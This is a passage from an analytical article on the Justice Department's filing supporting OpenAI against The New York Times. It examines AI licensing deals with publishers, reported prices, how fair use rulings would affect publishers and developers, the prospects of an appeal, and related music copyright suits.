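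Woodward publicly defended the filing by citing competition with foreign adversaries, and some evidence suggests that this concern is not just a pretext for attacking the Times. Waldvogel reports that in June the Department also cited national security when it asked a Mississippi judge to dismiss a suit by the NAACP and environmental groups against Elon Musk's company xAI over the construction of a data centre. No newspaper was involved in that dispute, but the Department's request does support the view that it readily sides with AI companies.

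The Department's supporters can fairly say that a judge can assess its legal reasoning without trusting the people who signed the filing, since Sag had defended much of it for more than a decade. Judge Stein can also check a citation to *Authors Guild v. Google* himself. Supporters can't say the same of the predictions about security and competition. The Department has given Stein little evidence, for example, that licence fees would create an oligopoly.

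## What the filing means for publishers and AI licensing

AI developers already pay some news publishers, and the US Department of Justice says publishers can keep selling access to live and paywalled articles even if training is fair use. If the court rules for OpenAI, a publisher's losses would therefore depend on what it can sell.

### What a publisher can sell

Many AI contracts combine two or more of the following.

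| What the publisher sells | What the developer gets | Value if training is fair use |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train on the archive | Freedom to copy old articles into training data without being sued | Mostly lost |
| Access | A feed of new articles, or entry behind a paywall | Kept |
| Display in answers | The right to quote articles or summarise them closely for users | Mostly kept |
| Release from past claims | The end of a lawsuit, or a promise not to bring one | Lost for training, kept for collection and outputs |

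A training licence would still have some value if the court ruled for OpenAI. A developer might want clean, dated copies of a publisher's archive, or permission that also applies in Europe, where publishers can opt out of data mining.

Access is valuable for reasons that have little to do with copyright. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a deal Anthropic signed with the Associated Press just before the November midterm elections. On election night, people who asked Claude for polling data got up-to-the-minute answers credited to the AP. Copyright doesn't protect facts, such as a candidate's three-point lead, but a developer that wants them within minutes has to get them from someone.

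A publisher can charge AI developers for access only if it can block those that don't pay. The Times has a paywall and engineers to defend it, but a local newspaper that depends on search traffic and puts every article on the open web can withhold much less.

The value of display rights depends on how much of an article the developer wants to show. OpenAI needs permission for ChatGPT to reproduce four paragraphs of an investigation, but probably not for it to report the main finding in a sentence.

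When publishers release an AI developer from past claims, they often grant it a licence as well. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. If the courts finally held that training was fair use, publishers would have no training claims to give up. They might still have claims over how a developer obtained their work. Anthropic settled such claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

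*Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Matt Topic, a lawyer for The Intercept, calling the Department's position an "unprecedented, uncompensated transfer of IP rights" to technology companies. This is a fair complaint about archives, but the Department would still let publishers sell access and sue over outputs that copy their articles.

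### What developers pay

Publishers rarely disclose their prices, so most of the known figures come from press reports. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported what OpenAI pays News Corp, and in 2025 it reported what Amazon pays the Times. It also reported the price of News Corp's deal with Meta, according to Davies's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026) describes what Meta gets from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster.

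| Deal | Date | Reported price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology | Current and archived articles, for ChatGPT's answers and to improve OpenAI's products |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training Amazon's models, and showing summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa |
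| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Use in Meta's AI products |
| Newsmax and Meta | July 2026 | Undisclosed | Archived and current articles, to train search tools and answer users' searches |
| Associated Press and Anthropic | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Polling data on election night |

Publishers elsewhere receive smaller sums. Tobitt cites a report that OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million a year to the publisher of the Times of India and $3 million to the Indian Express Group.

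Even the large deals cover only a small part of a large news company's costs. The Times costs about $2 billion a year to run, and Amazon's fee would cover roughly 1% of that. People Inc., a magazine publisher, reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta as a significant contributor, but that figure also includes revenue from Apple News, which is not an AI licence.

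The prices don't show what permission to train is worth, because most of the contracts include other things. Meta may pay News Corp $50 million a year, but outsiders can't tell how much of that is for training. If it is $5 million, a fair use ruling would put a tenth of the fee at risk when the contract came up for renewal. If it is $40 million, News Corp could lose most of the fee at that point.

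On its page about the lawsuit, OpenAI lists more than 20 publications as partners, including Axios, The Atlantic and Vox Media, and says they work with it to reach new audiences and build products. It doesn't present these deals as training licences, which is consistent with its position that it needs no permission to train.

Large publishers often license their content to one AI developer while suing another. The Times licenses its content to Amazon and is suing OpenAI. CNN has deals with Meta and Google but is suing Perplexity, an AI search company. USA Today's owner has a deal with Meta and recently sued OpenAI. A credible threat to sue may help publishers get a better price, which is one reason a fair use ruling would matter even to those that never go to court.

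Abu-Fadel reports, citing the journalism site Nieman Lab, that small publishers have seen little licensing revenue from OpenAI and that few can afford to sue. To share the cost, more than 30 local newspaper companies, which together own 400 titles, have jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Bargaining since the filing

No public evidence shows that the filing has lowered a price, ended a negotiation or persuaded a publisher to drop a lawsuit. Publishers have kept signing deals and filing suits since September.

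By early November, CNN and the British newspaper group Reach had signed AI deals with Google. A group of Canadian publishers was suing Anthropic, and several US newspapers, including the Times, had sued Brave, which makes a web browser and search engine. Later that month, Davies reported that Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker, had signed a multi-year deal with Meta.

Apple announced the broadest new programme on 30 November. The company will pay publishers for past and live reporting that Siri uses in its answers (Scire, *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, 2026). It offered terms to more than 20 news organisations, some of them local (Editor and Publisher, *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*, 2026). The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Apple has set aside a pool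 of money, which it will divide according to how much of each publisher's work Siri uses.

These deals are weak evidence that the filing had no effect. Apple's talks began before the filing. Katz (2026) reported on them in mid-August in *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content*. Apple is also paying mainly to use publishers' content in answers, and the Department did not argue that developers could do that for free. The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross, four weeks after the filing, would have strengthened publishers' position while the filing weakened it. Because the contract terms are secret, nobody outside the negotiations can separate the two effects.

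Anthropic's deal with the AP is the most interesting of the new ones because the filing might have encouraged AI companies not to buy licences. In August, media executives said Anthropic believed that fair use covered its use of their work and had no plans to license it. Two months after the government endorsed that view of training, Anthropic was paying a news organisation for the first time. But the reported deal covers only polling data, so Anthropic has not conceded that it must pay for training.

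Publishers bargained as a group in a dispute over Meta's business terms. In October, Meta published new terms for companies with business accounts on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads, which legal experts read as permission to scrape those companies' websites. *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Meta removed the word "train" a day after the terms became news, but publishers still objected. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 publishers, said the terms could make its members choose between giving up their content and losing their audience on Meta's services. Meta said it was not changing how it crawls the web, but it postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November.

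Meta already had a 2025 ruling, in *Kadrey*, that its training was fair use. Meta's first draft suggests that a developer may want permission anyway. Permission can protect the developer from claims to which fair use is no defense, such as breach of a website's terms, and from the risk that another court will rule differently.

### Whether licences could cover a training set

The Department took no position on whether developers could license everything they train on. Matthew Sag thinks they could not. He accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does at ASCAP, which sells music performance licences on behalf of songwriters and publishers, but he argues that it "simply won't scale into the billions". He thinks the deals that make headlines cover a tiny fraction of the text a leading model needs. He expects a market only for access to valuable collections under one owner's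 control, such as Reddit's.

A rough calculation supports him on the numbers. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the 6.3 million articles that the publishers' experts found in OpenAI's training data averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 6.3 billion tokens, or about 0.06% of a training set of 10 trillion. A developer that licensed all the articles would still have to deal with the owners of almost all the rest of the text. Finding and contacting a billion owners at $5 each would cost $5 billion, before any licensing fees.

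Publishers respond by pointing to existing licences. In a brief supporting music publishers who are suing Anthropic, the Association of American Publishers, the Authors Guild and two other groups included a chart of such agreements, according to Publishers Weekly. HarperCollins and the academic publisher Taylor & Francis have licensed work to Microsoft, and Wiley has deals with several smaller AI companies. In Stein's court, the talent agency Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation argue that training licences are workable, though Hendrix notes that they formally support neither side.

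Both arguments can be right. The existing deals show that a developer can license a newspaper archive or an academic catalogue, where one company can sign for many works, but not that it could license the open web. Sag's argument shows why nobody can sign a contract for every blog post, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't have paid the Times.

The Department warns that if developers had to pay only the owners who were easy to find, the money would go mainly to large companies. A blogger's work might be just as useful for training a model, but she would have no licensing contract and probably no lawyer.

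Under a collective licence, developers would pay one organisation, which would divide the money among every owner who registered. Publishers have started to build such schemes. In September 2025 a group that included Reddit, Yahoo and Ziff Davis backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets website owners state their price in a file that crawlers can read. The group also backed a collective that would negotiate for its members. No major AI developer had agreed to pay through the scheme when it launched.

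Deciding how such an organisation should divide the money is hard. Suppose developers paid $1 billion a year, and the collective shared it equally among 10 trillion tokens. An article of 1,000 tokens would earn ten cents. All 6.3 million articles together would earn $630,000, less than Amazon reportedly pays the Times in two weeks. Publishers would therefore want a formula that paid more for good journalism than for spam, but everyone else in the collective would have to agree to it.

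Payment by use is much more practical for retrieval than for training, which may be one reason developers are more willing to pay for retrieval. Apple can count the articles Siri fetches and base payments on that count, much as ASCAP can base payments on how often a song is played. But nobody can reliably trace a sentence in ChatGPT's answer to one article among the billions of texts used in training.

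### What each ruling would mean

Stein could rule that training is fair use, rule that it is not, reach different conclusions for different stages or sources of text, or leave the question for a trial.

| Ruling | Large publisher | Small publisher | OpenAI | Start-up that trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training is fair use | Earns less from its archive, but can still sell access and display | Has little prospect of payment for articles on the open web | Avoids the largest claim, but not those over other stages | Trains without fees on text it obtains lawfully |
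| Training infringes | Can claim damages and ask more for licences | Gains mainly if it registered its articles in time | Owes damages and needs licences for new models | Needs licences or much less text |
| Split by stage or source | Gains most if it has a paywall or a live news service | Gains little if its articles were free to read | Keeps general training, but pays for some sources or for retrieval | Has to keep records of where its text came from |
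| Trial | Can afford to wait | Depends on other publishers' lawyers | Still faces possible damages on every claim | Has to plan without knowing its costs |

If a court ruled that training is fair use, publishers' existing contracts would still stand, so Amazon would owe the Times its fee until their agreement ended. Developers might also renew some training licences while an appeal was pending, in case the ruling was overturned. In the longer run, publishers would have more reason to put articles behind paywalls and block crawlers, because access would be the main thing they had left to sell. Small newspapers could not easily do this because they need people to find their work.

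If training is infringement, a small publisher would not automatically be paid. A local newspaper might have 5,000 articles in the training data but have registered only 500 of them before OpenAI copied them. It would receive $375,000 for those 500 at the ordinary statutory minimum, if a court counted each article separately, but it would have to prove its actual losses for the other 4,500. Nieman Lab suggests that a favourable precedent could give small publishers more leverage and new revenue, which is plausible for those who can negotiate together. A developer dealing with them one at a time might license a few large archives and leave out the rest.

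OpenAI could not respond to such a ruling just by deleting the articles from its servers, because what a model has learned from an article is spread across its parameters. Removing it completely would normally mean retraining the model. This would give the publishers a strong position in settlement talks, even if Stein refused to order OpenAI to stop using its current models.

The ruling would affect many AI start-ups only indirectly, because they pay to use a model from OpenAI or one of its competitors. Their costs would rise if the developer raised its prices to cover licences. A start-up that trains its own model would have a more serious problem, because it would need to license the text before it had any customers.

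Stein could split his ruling in two ways. He might approve training but reject some of ChatGPT's retrieval, as the Wikimedia Foundation proposed, according to Rijo. Or he might approve training only on text that OpenAI obtained lawfully. Either ruling would be easier to reconcile with the Second Circuit's decisions than a complete win for one side, because that court allowed Google to scan books for a search tool but did not allow TVEyes to supply whole news segments.

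Making fair use depend on how OpenAI obtained each article would favour publishers whose articles it could get only by breaking a licence or bypassing a paywall. Publishers that made their work free to read would do worst, although many did so because they could not attract subscribers or wanted everyone to read the news. OpenAI disputes the publishers' account of how it obtained their articles, so the two sides would also argue at length over which articles belonged in each group.

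Stein might instead decide that the evidence about market harm conflicts too much for him to rule without a trial. A jury would then decide disputed facts, such as whether ChatGPT has taken readers from the Times. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Google v. Oracle*, the judge would still decide whether those facts amount to fair use. The largest publishers could most easily afford to wait. The Times recorded $4 million of AI litigation costs in its latest results, according to Ehsan, well below what Amazon reportedly pays the Times in a year.

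### The likely appeal

Whoever loses will almost certainly want to appeal but may have to wait. In federal court, a party normally cannot appeal until there is a final judgment on the whole case, and a ruling on training alone would leave the claims over retrieval and outputs undecided.

Stein could allow an early appeal by certifying that his ruling depends on an important and genuinely disputed question of law. The Second Circuit could then choose whether to hear it. If he ordered OpenAI to stop training on the articles, OpenAI could appeal that order immediately. Neither side could usually appeal a decision to hold a trial.

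*Ross* followed the early route. The Third Circuit decided the appeal in September 2026, 19 months after Bibas's February 2025 ruling. At the same pace, a ruling by Stein in early 2027 would lead to a Second Circuit decision in the second half of 2028. The appeals judges would decide questions of law without deferring to Stein.

The Supreme Court might take the case after that, especially if the Second Circuit disagreed with the Third Circuit about market harm. Publishers and developers will have to negotiate for years without a final answer. If each side expects to win, short contracts would suit both, because each would expect better terms at renewal.

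### Music and other cases

The outsiders who filed briefs in Stein's court include many companies outside the news business. Trade groups for record labels and music publishers support the plaintiffs, according to Hendrix, while Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators, support OpenAI and Microsoft.

The Department wrote only about text, referring to "copyrighted texts" and "written works". It says in a footnote that its arguments apply similarly to the other parties and to related cases, "including book authors and publishers". Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* (2026) notes that the filing never mentions recordings or compositions, but adds that a judge in a music case may still read the government's interpretation of the fair use test.

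The Department's argument applies most easily to song lyrics, which a language model processes in the same way as news articles. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 for training Claude on lyrics. If the Department is right about articles, training on lyrics is probably fair use too.

That would not settle the music publishers' other claims. They also allege that Claude reproduces lyrics on demand, and the Department concedes that an output may not be transformative if a model "reconstructs and disseminates" a protected work. Lyrics are short and often appear on many websites, so a model is more likely to memorise a whole lyric than a whole newspaper investigation.

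The filing covers even less of a newer suit against Anthropic by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell. Two of the suit's four counts accuse Anthropic of torrenting the publishers' works, which means getting them through a file-sharing system that pirates often use. The Department did not defend the way works are collected.

The argument is harder to apply to Suno and Udio, which generate finished songs from a user's description. The Department calls training transformative partly because a language model can do many things that newspapers don't do. Suno and Udio are trained on recordings that people play for pleasure, and the songs they generate have the same use. A court that follows *Ross* and looks at the finished product could easily find that the two purposes overlap.

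The Department's view of market harm would help Suno and Udio much more. Universal Music and Sony Music argue that AI-generated songs compete directly with the recordings used in training. Under the Department's view, that competition counts only if the new songs resemble the old ones closely enough. Section 114 of the Copyright Act strengthens this argument for music, because it allows anyone to imitate the sound of a recording as long as they make the new sounds themselves. The labels can reply that their complaint is about the copies made in training, and that section 114 doesn't permit copying the recordings themselves.

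Sag's objection about billions of owners is also weaker in music, where three companies control a large share of commercial recordings. In autumn 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno. The settlements included plans for licensed services. If these services succeed, Suno will struggle to argue that nobody could license enough music to train a useful model.

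Outside music, the filing matters most to the book publishers' recent suits against Google and Meta, because those suits concern text and, as Albanese explains, rely on market dilution. A Second Circuit ruling in OpenAI's case would bind the Manhattan judge hearing the labels' suit against Udio, but not the Massachusetts and California courts hearing the suits against Suno and Anthropic.
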